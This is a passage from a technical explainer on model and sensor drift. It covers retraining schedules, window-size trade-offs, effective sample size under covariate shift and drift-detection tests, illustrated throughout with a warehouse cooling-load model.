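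Yun and colleagues attribute the rise to gradual sensor drift. But the training data came from winter and early spring and the last test period from early summer, so part of the rise may be seasonal. The reference sensors were just the more expensive sensor in each pair and may have drifted too. All the data come from one building.

A calibration in New York City held up for longer. Hojeily, Covert and colleagues (2025), in *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability*, kept one package of low-cost sensors beside reference instruments for 16 months and used it to calibrate the packages at 38 other sites. They later brought 25 packages back from the field for a second comparison, when the packages were 98 to 424 days old. Most errors were about the same size as before, and the average ozone error fell from 5.2 to 4.3 parts per billion. The main exception was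 nitrogen dioxide, for which most packages older than 300 days read too high, by up to about 50%, as a worn-out ozone filter in the sensor would cause.

These were the ages of the sensors, however, not of the calibration, which Hojeily and colleagues trained on three weeks from every month of the record. Their result shows that ageing sensors can remain usable while the training data stay current. They didn't test an old model, so their result doesn't contradict the decline in London, where the calibrations weren't updated all winter.

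The time since a sensor's last calibration is no more uniform a guide. Hurst and colleagues kept four oxygen sensors of the same type in one tank, at a constant temperature, for 17 days. The four drifted by different amounts. A fixed calibration interval would spend as much effort on the steady sensors as on the unsteady ones, so Hurst and colleagues divided the same number of calibrations according to need:

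1. Every hour, a statistical model estimates how uncertain each sensor's baseline and sensitivity have become.
2. Each sensor keeps a minimum frequency of calibration, so that nobody forgets the steady ones.
3. The rest of the budget goes to the sensors in proportion to their share of the total uncertainty.
4. The new interval is a weighted average of the old one and the one just calculated, which prevents sudden jumps.

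This cut the mean squared error by 11.4% on average. The error fell at every budget except the largest, one calibration every 10 hours, where it rose by about 10%.

An endpoint that answers immediately can estimate drift only from past calibrations. When Hurst and colleagues corrected for drift this way, the error of one sensor fell by 30% and the errors of the other three barely changed. When they also used calibrations made after the readings, the average reduction was larger, at more than 20%.

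### When retraining pays

Retraining on new rows gives the training data a later end date, but it takes labels, computing time and someone's attention. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared ways of timing retraining in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run had a stream of cases, a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a delay before a retrained model came into use. In the artificial data, the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed halfway through. The table gives the average accuracy after that change for models that did not update between retrainings. In the last column, the rule switched back and forth every 1,000 cases.

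| When the model is retrained | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| When a statistical test finds that the error rate has changed | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The fixed schedule did best when the rule changed once. The error threshold often reacted to noise, and when retraining was quick, it used up its budget before the real change occurred. The statistical test was too conservative and missed many gradual changes. When changes recurred, the error threshold did better than the schedule, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

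With a delay of 520 cases and a retraining due every 500, every other retraining was skipped because a new one couldn't start while another was in progress. Scheduled retraining still lost less than one percentage point of accuracy after a single change. Retraining triggered by an error threshold did better with delay, improving from 0.493 to 0.717 after an abrupt change, because the delay kept it from using up its budget so early.

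The timing of retraining mattered much less than whether the model also learned from each new case as its label arrived. With such incremental updates, every policy, including never retraining, had an accuracy of about 0.77 on the artificial data. Dasari found practically important differences between policies in 44 of 54 comparisons for frozen models, but in none of the 54 for incrementally updated ones. For an incrementally updated model, the date of the last full retraining is therefore almost irrelevant, and the date of the last label is more useful to ask for. Dasari tested only a linear classifier that received each label immediately. A warehouse that sends back its measured loads every hour comes close to that condition.

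Triggered retraining did better in other studies. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), on forecasting the capacity needs of computer systems, retraining when a drift detector triggered it took half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule and gave lower errors on half of the series. Scheduled retraining also has no standard interval. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best interval was 3 to 4 weeks for one collection of sales data and 8 to 10 weeks for another. When the forecasts included uncertainty estimates, the best intervals shortened to about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) also found that uncertainty estimates need somewhat more frequent retraining, although in some cases no retraining was best. An endpoint that returns a prediction interval may therefore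 go out of date sooner than one that returns a single number.

Updating a building's model can improve its accuracy even when the building hasn't changed. In *Adapting to Change*, Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) simulated houses over five to seven years and compared a model fitted once with models that kept learning. Their best method improved accuracy by 28.1% in houses that stayed the same and by 34.9% in houses with renovations or new occupants. Much of the benefit apparently came from filling gaps in the early data, which often didn't cover every season.

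Shifted inputs alone are a poor reason to retrain. Dasari examined 590,000 card and online payments, some of them fraudulent. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of 428 features had shifted, but performance fell inconsistently or not at all. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) also reports clear shifts in fraud data with no significant drop in a model's performance. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the size of a shift doesn't determine how much harm it does. A short lag in one feature may matter a great deal even if losing a whole group of other columns hardly matters.

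Dasari left the fraud data out of the main comparison, which included only datasets where an old model measurably lost accuracy. Three of the five candidate datasets failed this screening. On the network-intrusion data, which passed, scheduled retraining raised accuracy from 0.287 to 0.844, but that dataset was selected because an old model lost accuracy on it. An operator who hasn't yet seen any loss of accuracy shouldn't expect as large a gain.

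Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the choice as a decision under uncertainty. They add up two costs over a planning period:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the average errors in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining, converted into units of error over one period. The method starts from a small set of earlier models and records how each performed on later data. A simple regression then predicts a model's error, even for models that nobody has trained yet, from its training date, the date of use, the gap between them and a measure of how far the data have shifted. To guard against optimistic forecasts, the method recommends retraining now only if the 95th percentile of total cost is lower than it would be if the operator waited.

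This method gave the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets. An earlier cost-based method did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. On electricity prices, the newer method retrained an average of 0.1 times per run when the retraining cost was high (α = 0.9) and 2.5 times when it was low (α = 0.1). With perfect foresight, the best choice would have been to retrain 0 and 5.6 times, respectively.

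Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L)

T is the number of occasions on which the operator could retrain, and L is the most that one period's newer training data can change the error. Suppose the warehouse's operator reviews the model monthly for a year and each month's new data changes the average error by at most 0.1 kW. Retraining then can't be worthwhile if it costs more than an average error of 12.1 kW lasting a month would. This limit is cautious. On one artificial dataset, it ruled out retraining only above α = 0.96, while the best plan stopped retraining at about 0.5. The operator also has to estimate L, which is hard before conditions change.

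### What a caller can infer from an age

A caller can use the end date of the training data to identify changes the model can't account for. If the warehouse staff installed a new loading door on 1 June and the data end on 8 May, the model can't account for the door, however well it did in testing. The operator may not know about the door, so the caller may be the only one who can make this connection. A calendar date is more useful than an age such as "85 days" because the caller can compare it directly with a maintenance log.

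The start date of the training data is almost as useful as the end date. Together they show that the data covers one spring and no summer, which is a better reason to doubt a prediction made on 1 August than the time since retraining.

The time since retraining can also indicate a missed update. If the operator normally retrains the model on new rows every month, a gap of 85 days suggests that at least one update failed or that nobody ran it. A caller who doesn't know the schedule can't tell whether the operator neglected the model or made a sound decision that retraining wasn't worthwhile.

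Callers can't calculate a model's error in kilowatts from the time since it was retrained, because two models of the same age, trained on the same data, may have lost very different amounts of accuracy. Recent retraining is equally weak evidence of reliability, because even training data that ended yesterday may include only ten rows near today's temperature.

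## How many training samples, and how recent

The warehouse's operator could get more rows near today's temperature by using a longer record, but the oldest rows might come from conditions that no longer hold. A model fitted only to the latest rows avoids this problem but is more affected by chance. Learning theorists have combined the two effects in one formula, which shows why adding more rows can't make up for their being out of date.

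### Noise against drift

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider a learner that receives one sample per time step while conditions keep changing. The best-known form of their bound concerns yes/no predictions, so suppose the endpoint predicts whether the warehouse needs a second chiller. The operator measures a classifier's error rate on the latest r samples. On average, this differs from its error rate under present conditions by no more than about

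√(ν/r) + r × Δ

- r is the number of recent samples, or the window.
- ν is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. For straight boundaries on a chart of temperature against humidity, ν is 3.
- Δ is the most that any classifier's error rate can change between one sample and the next.

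The first term is the statistical error, which arises because a finite sample represents the average conditions in the window imperfectly. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√r and is larger for a flexible model family, which has more ways to fit noise.

The second term is the drift error, the gap between the average conditions in the window and present conditions. Conditions t steps ago differ from present conditions by at most t × Δ, and no sample is more than r steps old, so the gap is at most r × Δ. This bound is loose, since the average sample is only half that old. The total error is at most the sum of the two terms.

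For example, let ν = 3 and Δ = 0.0001, and set the constants that the formula omits to 1. With hourly samples, an error rate can then change by up to 0.24 percentage points a day. The sum is smallest where its slope with respect to r is zero, which gives

best r = (ν / 4Δ²)^(1/3) ≈ 420

| Window (samples) | Statistical error | Drift error | Bound | Bound 720 samples later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.010 | 0.183 | 0.255 |
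| 420 | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| 1,200 | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.242 |
| 2,000 | 0.039 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.311 |

The last column shows the bound if the operator leaves the model unchanged for another 720 hours, or 30 days. Every training sample is then 720 steps older, so the drift term becomes (r + 720) × Δ and the bound rises by 0.072 whatever r is. A larger sample reduces only the first term. The warehouse model is 85 days old on 1 August, and by then the increase is 0.204, more than the whole bound for a new model with the best window.

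These figures are worst-case limits with simplified constants, so they aren't estimates of the error rate an operator should expect. They are more useful for showing how the best window and the bound change with the speed of drift. If conditions drifted eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and the bound would double. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. They also derive a version for linear regression, with 1/√r in place of √(ν/r), so the same trade-off applies to predictions in kilowatts.

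### Letting the data choose the window

Operators rarely know Δ. They can't estimate the drift directly either, as Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, points out, because each moment's conditions supply only one sample. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm compares windows instead:

1. Start with the latest sample, so r = 1.
2. Find the largest difference that any classifier in the family shows between its error rates on the latest r samples and on the latest 2r.
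3. If the difference is at most four times the statistical error allowed for r samples, double r and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and keep r.

The learner can do step 2 without checking each of the many classifiers separately. It reverses the labels in the newer half of the 2r samples and trains one classifier on both halves together. If that classifier does well on both halves, the rule has changed, because if the halves had followed the same rule before the reversal, a classifier that did well on one would do badly on the other.

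The algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, without using the rate of drift. It can also use more data than a window calculated from Δ, because its guarantee depends on how far past conditions were from present ones. For example, conditions that alternate between day and night may change at every step but never move far away.

However, the constants limit the algorithm's practical use. With ν = 3, the omitted constants set to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the threshold in step 3 is larger than any possible difference until r reaches 4,096. On the warehouse's 1,200 rows, the algorithm would therefore always keep doubling r until it reached 1,024, however much conditions had changed.

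Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare models instead. They fit one model to a long window and others to shorter, more recent ones. If the long-window model does clearly worse than a short-window model on the short window's own data, they reject the long window. They keep the longest window that passes every comparison. The method also works with squared error, so it suits a cooling-load model. They tested it on nurse staffing, using records of emergency visits in New York City. Decisions based on data more than six months old cost twice as much as decisions based on the previous week. The adaptive window cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with various alternatives.

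Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, use a bootstrap to define "clearly worse". They redraw the short window's rows at random many times, refit the model each time, and record how much worse the refitted models do on the original rows. These differences come from chance alone, so a high percentile of them, such as the 90th, can serve as the threshold. In their tests on simulated and real financial data, this approach often did better than fixed windows and Huang and Wang's method, but not in every scenario.

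An operator can also give rows gradually less weight as they age. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weight for each past period when many small, random changes add up. If sampling noise dominates, pooling all the data is best. If the changes dominate, the best weights favour the latest period or decline exponentially with age, depending on how the changes persist. The method covers only the changes that remain after the operator has accounted for predictable ones, such as the seasons.

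### Short training periods in practice

According to *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), adding older data to a small set of recent data can make it less valuable. But the shortest window isn't necessarily best, even after a change. In an experiment in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), an anomaly detector with a window of 2,000 adapted more slowly after a drift than one with a window of 100, but eventually performed better. The detector with a window of 1,000 had the second-best recovery and adapted considerably sooner than the one with a window of 2,000.

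Barrett and Mishra (2025), in *Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms*, report better results from shorter training periods. They placed a cheap carbon dioxide sensor at the Cape Point weather station in South Africa and calibrated it against the station's precise instrument. The table gives their random forest's average error in parts per million (ppm).

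| Training period | Tested on Sept–Oct 2022 | Tested on Jan–Feb 2023 | Tested on Mar–Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, Sept–Oct 2022 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 2.79 |
| Eleven days, Jan–Feb 2023 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 2.98 |
| Seven months, Mar–Oct 2023 | 12.89 | 3.07 | 1.98 |

This is weak evidence for short windows. The 0.45 ppm for the eleven-day period comes from testing the model on its own training period, when the true concentration also varied less than in the six weeks of 2022. The seven-month model did badly on the other periods, but both came before its training data, whereas an endpoint makes predictions from readings taken after the training data.

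Only one test in the table compares two training periods on the same later data. From March to October 2023, the eleven-day model did slightly worse than the six-week model, although its training data were three months newer. The order was the same with a second type of model, support vector regression (3.00 and 2.77 ppm). All four calibrations had an R² of about −0.1, so they were less accurate than always predicting the period's average. The training periods differed in season and age as well as length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

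### What 1,200 rows are worth in warmer weather

Under covariate shift, the usefulness of a training set depends on how many of its rows resemble the new conditions, not on how old they are. An hour at 25 °C in April shows the same load as an hour at 25 °C in July, so a window that discards old rows may discard useful ones. The effective sample size is the number of rows from present conditions that would be as informative as the whole training set. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) uses a similar idea for ageing data and defines a data set's "effectiveness" as its equivalent size divided by its actual size.

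The usual calculation starts from importance weighting, a way of fitting a model to old data for use in new conditions. Each row gets a weight w, which is the probability density of its temperature now divided by the density in training. If hours at 25 °C have become four times as common, each such row counts four times. The effective sample size is then

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

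If all n weights are equal, this gives n. If one row carries all the weight, it gives 1.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work this out for bell curves that shift without changing width. Let z be a temperature's distance from the training mean in standard deviations, so that 20 °C is z = 1 in the warehouse. Suppose the mean rises by δ standard deviations. Dividing the new bell curve by the old one gives

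w = exp(δz − δ²/2)

Over the training data, these weights average 1, so their sum is about n. For a standard bell curve, the average of exp(az) is exp(a²/2). With a = 2δ, the average squared weight is therefore

exp(−δ²) × exp(2δ²) = exp(δ²)

Substituting both results into the definition gives

n_eff = n² / (n × exp(δ²)) = n × exp(−δ²)

A 5 °C rise in average temperature is one standard deviation. After that rise, a row at 10 °C has a weight of 0.22, a row at 25 °C has a weight of 4.5, and the 1,200 training rows are about as useful as 440 rows from the warmer conditions. That number falls to about 22 after a rise of 10 °C, and to about 4 in a July that averages 27 °C.

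Adding features can reduce the effective sample size further. If d independent features each shift by δ standard deviations, the formula becomes n × exp(−dδ²). A rise of one standard deviation in both temperature and humidity would reduce the effective sample size of the 1,200 rows to about 160. Maia Polo and Vicente show that extra features never increase the effective sample size, whether or not they are related to the outcome. On ten real data sets with artificial shifts, selecting the useful features before weighting gave better predictions than weighting with all of them.

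The formula gives the long-run effective sample size, but a calculation from the actual rows can give a much larger number. After a 10 °C rise, rows near 35 °C contribute most to the sum of squared weights. The warehouse almost certainly has none, so the sum is too small, and an operator who calculates the effective sample size from the rows will usually get one that is too large, above 22.

### When effective sample size misleads

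The formula is too pessimistic for a model whose form matches the true relationship. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an ordinary, unweighted fit is then within a constant factor of the best possible. In the paper's linear regression example, the extra error from estimating the line grows with δ², far more slowly than exp(δ²).

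If the load followed a straight line with one slope and one intercept, Ge and colleagues' result implies that a shift would multiply this extra error by (2 + δ²)/2. Dividing 1,200 by that factor gives the number of unshifted rows that would produce the same extra error.

| Rise in average temperature | Rows by the weighting formula | Rows if a straight line is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1,200 | 1,200 |
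| 5 °C | 440 | 800 |
| 10 °C | 22 | 400 |
| 12 °C | 4 | 310 |

The real warehouse's load curve bends at 18 °C, but a model with an adjustable bend would have a similar advantage. It could learn the slope above the bend from about 330 rows and extend it to 35 °C. But the training data can't confirm that the load keeps rising at the same rate above the hottest temperature recorded, and the larger numbers in the last column depend on that assumption.

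If the model has the wrong form, weighting can help. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that a weighted fit converges on the best approximation for the new conditions instead of the training conditions. They show that this also holds for flexible models that can't represent the true relation exactly. For the warehouse's straight line and an average of 25 °C, weighting would estimate the steeper slope of 2.76 kW per degree, but with only about 22 rows' worth of information.

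Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighted fits also requires an upper limit on the weights. With two bell curves of equal width, the weights have no upper limit because they keep growing as the temperature rises. Gogolashvili and colleagues find that capping the largest weights can make the fit converge faster if the operator chooses the cap well.

Effective sample size can also overstate how useful the training data still is, because it measures only the overlap between old and new readings. If the thermometer reads 2 °C high, δ is 0.4 and the effective sample size of the 1,200 rows is still about 1,020, but a previously correct model now predicts 6 kW too much on warm days. A new loading door doesn't change the outdoor readings, so the effective sample size stays at 1,200 even though the model's predictions are now wrong.

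### Correlated hours and single summers

The calculations so far treat each row as independent, but the temperature at 3 p.m. is a good guide to the temperature at 4 p.m. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the standard correction for a series of N readings:

n_eff = N / (1 + 2 × sum of the autocorrelations)

An autocorrelation is the correlation between readings a fixed number of steps apart. If it is ρ for neighbouring readings and is multiplied by ρ with each further step, the autocorrelations sum to ρ/(1 − ρ). The formula simplifies to N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) uses for correlated training data. In the paper's simulations, models trained on strongly correlated samples (ρ = 0.8) had larger errors than models trained on the same number of less correlated samples.

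With an hourly ρ of 0.95, the warehouse's 1,200 readings would be equivalent to about 31 independent ones, fewer than one per day. The reduction can be similarly large in real weather records. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) gives examples in which 40 years of monthly observations (480 in total) are equivalent to only about 50 or 25 independent ones for estimating the correlation between two series.

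For the warehouse, the figure of 31 describes how well the data show which temperatures occur. The relation between temperature and load may be better known, because correlated temperatures alone don't make the fitted slope less precise if the model has the right form and its errors are independent from hour to hour. But errors in a building often persist, for example when a large delivery of warm goods raises the load for a whole day. The operator should therefore check the autocorrelation of the model's errors as well as that of the readings.

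Correlation also changes the best window, because Mazzetto and Upfal assume independent samples. If 39 hourly rows carry as much information as one independent sample, as in the example with ρ = 0.95, a rough correction is to replace r with r/39 in the statistical term. The best window then grows from 420 hours to about 1,430, or 60 days, and the bound rises from 0.13 to 0.43. Li and colleagues adapt their bootstrap to correlated data by resampling blocks of consecutive rows, which preserves the data's short-term patterns.

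A year of training data covers only one summer, however often the sensors are read. Hourly readings give 8,760 rows, about 2,200 of them from summer, and readings every minute would give 60 times as many. If that summer was unusually dry, or the warehouse was half empty, all the summer rows reflect that.

A window of consecutive recent rows also can't include last August without including the winter and spring in between. Importance weighting can give more weight to last August's rows because their temperatures match, but it doesn't account for changes to the building since then.

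## Detecting the shift and judging whether it matters

An operator can check for a shift in the readings without labels, because the training temperatures and the temperatures in recent requests are both stored. The training rows serve as the reference window, and a statistical test measures how unlikely the recent readings would be if nothing had changed. If the test raises an alarm, the operator needs other evidence to tell whether the weather or the thermometer is responsible, and whether the predictions have become worse.

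### Four ways to compare old and new temperatures

Suppose that the warehouse's recent readings average 20 °C, which is 5 °C above the training average, with the same bell-curve shape and the same standard deviation of 5 °C. The simplest measure is the difference of means in training standard deviations:

d = (recent mean − training mean) / training standard deviation

Here d is 1. A caller can easily understand this number, but it measures only the change in the average. If days became hotter and nights colder, so that the mean stayed the same but the standard deviation rose to 8 °C, d would be zero even though the share of hours above 25 °C would rise from 2% to 11%.

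The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the whole distribution. If F(t) is the share of readings at or below temperature t, the test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

D = max over t of |F_training(t) − F_recent(t)|

In the example, the gap is widest at 17.5 °C. About 69% of the training readings lie at or below that temperature, compared with 31% of the recent ones, so D is 0.38.

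The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where analysts check whether loan applicants still resemble the people in a scoring model's training data. The operator divides the training temperatures into bins, often ten bins with equal numbers of rows, and calculates

PSI = sum over the bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

where q is a bin's share of the training readings and p its share of the recent ones. The warehouse's hottest bin starts at 21.4 °C. It holds 10% of the training readings and 39% of the recent ones, so it adds 0.29 × 1.36 ≈ 0.39, and the PSI over all ten bins is about 0.93. By a common rule of thumb, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) review in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The index becomes infinite if a bin is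 empty in one of the periods, which is likely for the warehouse's coldest bin in July.

When a model has several features, an operator can train a classifier to distinguish old rows from new ones. The operator labels each row by its period, trains the classifier on some rows and tests it on the rest. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random new row a higher "new" score than a random old row. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. In the example, the best possible AUC using temperature alone is 0.76.

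The classifier is most useful when the relationship between features changes. If warm days used to be dry and are now humid, temperature and humidity may each have the same distribution as before, so testing one feature at a time would miss the change. But the classifier has to be flexible enough to use combinations of features. A tree ensemble can detect a pure change in correlation, but logistic regression on the raw values can't. The operator also has to leave out timestamps, because they would separate the periods perfectly.

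### How the number of readings changes the result

Two random samples never match exactly, so all these measures vary even when nothing has changed. With n training readings, m recent ones and no empty bins, the average PSI without any shift is roughly

(number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

For ten bins, 1,200 training rows and 50 recent readings, this gives 9 × 0.0208 ≈ 0.19, well above the usual alert threshold of 0.1. The table shows how the three measures depend on m in the warehouse, assuming independent readings and a 5% false-alarm rate for the mean and KS tests.

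| Recent readings | Difference in means that triggers an alarm | Shift that typically triggers a KS alarm | Average PSI with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 °C | 2.5 °C | 0.19 |
| 168 (one week) | 0.8 °C | 1.4 °C | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.01 |

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches from an unchanged set of census data. With a PSI threshold of 0.2, batches of 50 caused an alarm on all 30 days. Batches of 150 caused 12.2 alarms on average, batches of 200 caused 1.6, and batches of 300 or more caused none. The KS test gave at most 0.4 alarms in 30 days at any batch size, while a 5% test should give 1.5. The difference may arise because many census features take only a few distinct values, which makes the test less likely to raise an alarm.

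Singh also shifted one feature, age, by up to 20 years. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days after the shift began, while a logistic-regression classifier with an alarm threshold of 0.6 AUC did so on up to 46%. This comparison favours the KS test because only one feature shifted, and the classifier's advantage is in detecting shifts across combinations of features.

With large samples, the KS test instead flags shifts too small to matter. With 5,000 recent readings, it flags a shift of about half a degree, which would raise the warehouse's average load by only 0.4 kW. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare two samples of 100,000 customers, in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. Under the KS test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 0.15%, but few analysts would call the population unstable. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024)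 describes an obvious drift in outdoor temperature in a building's heating data, where the mean was 6.24 °C in the training set and 5.55 °C in the test set, but that difference alone is no reason to distrust a heating forecast.

The fixed PSI thresholds have both faults. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) concludes that they call for a new model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones. A better threshold takes the sample size into account, and du Pisanie and colleagues give a simple way to find one:

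1. Draw m readings at random from the bins, using the training shares as probabilities.
2. Calculate the PSI of this artificial sample.
3. Repeat many times and take the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

For a week's 168 readings and ten bins, this gives a threshold of about 0.10. With only 50 readings, slightly more than 5% of the artificial samples leave a bin empty and have an infinite PSI, so the operator would need fewer, larger bins to get a usable threshold. Such a threshold limits false alarms but doesn't indicate whether a shift is large enough to matter. To judge this, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measures of size, such as the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. With fine bins, the overlap in the warehouse example is 62%, and it would be 23% in a July that averages 27 °C.

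A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the distribution has not changed, so it does not measure the size of a shift. Red Hat's *Monitoring data drift*, a guide to a commercial monitoring product, wrongly describes the p-value of its mean-shift test as the probability that the new data come from the old distribution. The guide also presents p-values of 0.34 and 0.82 as signs of a little drift, but neither is evidence of drift.

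All these thresholds assume independent readings, but hourly temperatures are correlated. With an hourly autocorrelation of 0.95, a week of readings has an effective sample size of only about four, and the training rows have one of about 31. The difference in means that should trigger an alarm then rises from 0.8 °C to about 5 °C. An operator who ignores this will get alarms from ordinary warm and cool weeks. To see how large the differences between weeks usually are, the operator can compare each week of the training data with the remaining weeks, though the warehouse's fifty days contain only seven full weeks.

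Running more tests produces more false alarms. A 5% test that runs every day will raise about 18 false alarms a year on unchanged data, and testing 20 independent features at that level has a 64% chance of raising at least one each time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes real shifts harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it.

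### Alarms that return every summer

A test that compares new readings with a winter reference window raises an alarm every summer, and so does one that uses the warehouse's spring window. Raisch and colleagues classify seasonal weather as feature drift and note that it matters most when the training data cover less than a year. How often these alarms occur also depends on the test. *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025) reports that, on an artificial series whose mean rose and fell periodically, the KS test raised alarms very often and PSI raised very few. But a measure that rarely reacts to seasonal swings may also miss a fault that shifts the readings by the same amount.

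The usual remedy for seasonal false alarms is to compare July with the previous July. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, measured the effect of this method on business data. Their company's system flagged customers whose spending fell from one six-month period to the next, so it also flagged customers who were entering their quiet season. Between 28% and 50% of the apparent declines disappeared when the comparison used the same months of the previous year. The list of customers who needed attention shrank from 119 to 79.

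Islam and Mohammed also found limitations that apply to temperatures. The method needs at least a year of history, which the warehouse doesn't have. It also misses a decline that has since levelled off, because last year's figures are already low. Similarly, if the thermometer has read 2 °C high since before last July, both Julys contain the error and comparing them won't reveal it.

Another remedy is to condition on context, meaning circumstances that the operator expects to vary. If the control program starts calling the endpoint only in the afternoon, an ordinary test would compare afternoon temperatures with readings from all hours and raise an alarm. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) instead estimate how far the old and new distributions differ at each value of the context, here the time of day, and average those differences over the contexts in the recent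 data. To set the alarm threshold, they repeatedly relabel rows as "old" or "new" at random, with probabilities that depend on each row's context. They argue that the common alternative, making the detector less sensitive, also hides the changes that an operator wants to find.

The method works only where old and new contexts overlap. The spring rows include afternoons, so the operator can condition on the time of day, but they include no July readings, so the operator cannot condition on the month. The detector also does not flag changes that the context explains, even harmful ones. If the context were the regional weather, a heat wave would not raise an alarm, however wrong the model's predictions became.

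Some detectors avoid alarms caused by seasonal changes by comparing the latest readings with slightly older ones. But if a fault develops slowly, the older readings drift too. A thermometer that drifts by 0.02 °C a day shifts by only 0.14 °C in a week, too little to notice among ordinary changes in the weather, though its error reaches 2 °C after 100 days. *LE3D* (2022), a system for monitoring sensors on small devices, combines three detectors that work on streams of readings. One of them, ADWIN, can catch gradual drift because its window of readings can grow long. Another, the Page–Hinkley test, by default detects only increases in the mean, so it would overlook a thermometer that starts to read low.

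| Reference for recent readings | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All training rows | Readings unlike those the model learned from | Whether such readings are normal for the season |
| Same weeks of last year | Readings that are unusual for the season | A fault that is more than a year old, and gaps in the training data |
| Rows from the same time of day or weather | Changes that the time or weather doesn't explain | Harmful changes that the time or weather does explain |
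| The previous few weeks | Abrupt changes | Slow drift |

Comparing summer readings with spring training rows can raise a valid alarm even when the weather is normal for July, because the model has learned little about such weather. The operator therefore needs the training rows to judge whether the model was trained on similar conditions, and a same-season or conditional comparison to judge whether something unexpected has happened.

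### Changed weather or a faulty thermometer

Comparing a thermometer's readings with its own past readings can't show why they have changed. Banks have the same difficulty. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign. Each person then has one more enquiry on file, which raises the model's estimate of their risk, although nobody's finances have changed. A stability index can't distinguish this from a real change in the applicants.

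A second thermometer beside the first makes a fault much easier to detect, because the weather affects both and cancels out of the difference between them. If each reading has an independent random error of 0.3 °C, a single difference varies by about 0.4 °C and the average over 24 hours by less than 0.1 °C. A 2 °C fault would then stand out within a day, whereas with one thermometer, changes in the weather could hide it for weeks. The difference doesn't show which thermometer is wrong. It also stays near zero if both have the same fault, for instance because the afternoon sun heats both or because they came from the same batch and age alike.

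A nearby weather station isn't affected by the warehouse's wall, sun exposure or maintenance. But it may be warmer or cooler because of factors such as altitude or distance from the sea, so the operator should look for a change in the usual difference between the two readings for that hour and season. Stations can be faulty too, as the one at Albany airport was until 2020.

| Second thermometer on the wall | Nearby station | Likely cause |
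|---|---|---|
| Also higher than before | Also higher | Warmer weather |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Fault in the model's thermometer |
| Also higher than before | Unchanged | Local heat, or a fault that both thermometers share |

A calibration check against a known temperature is the most direct test, and it can resolve the last row of the table, but it covers only the conditions in which it was done. A thermometer that passes in a cool workshop may still read 2 °C high on a sunny wall.

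When nobody can make such checks often, an operator may be able to estimate the fault from the readings. In distribution matching, the operator assumes a form for the error, such as a constant offset, and adjusts the estimated error until the corrected readings have the same distribution as the reference. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated particle detectors. A neural network estimated the distance between the corrected and reference distributions, and training adjusted the correction to reduce that distance.

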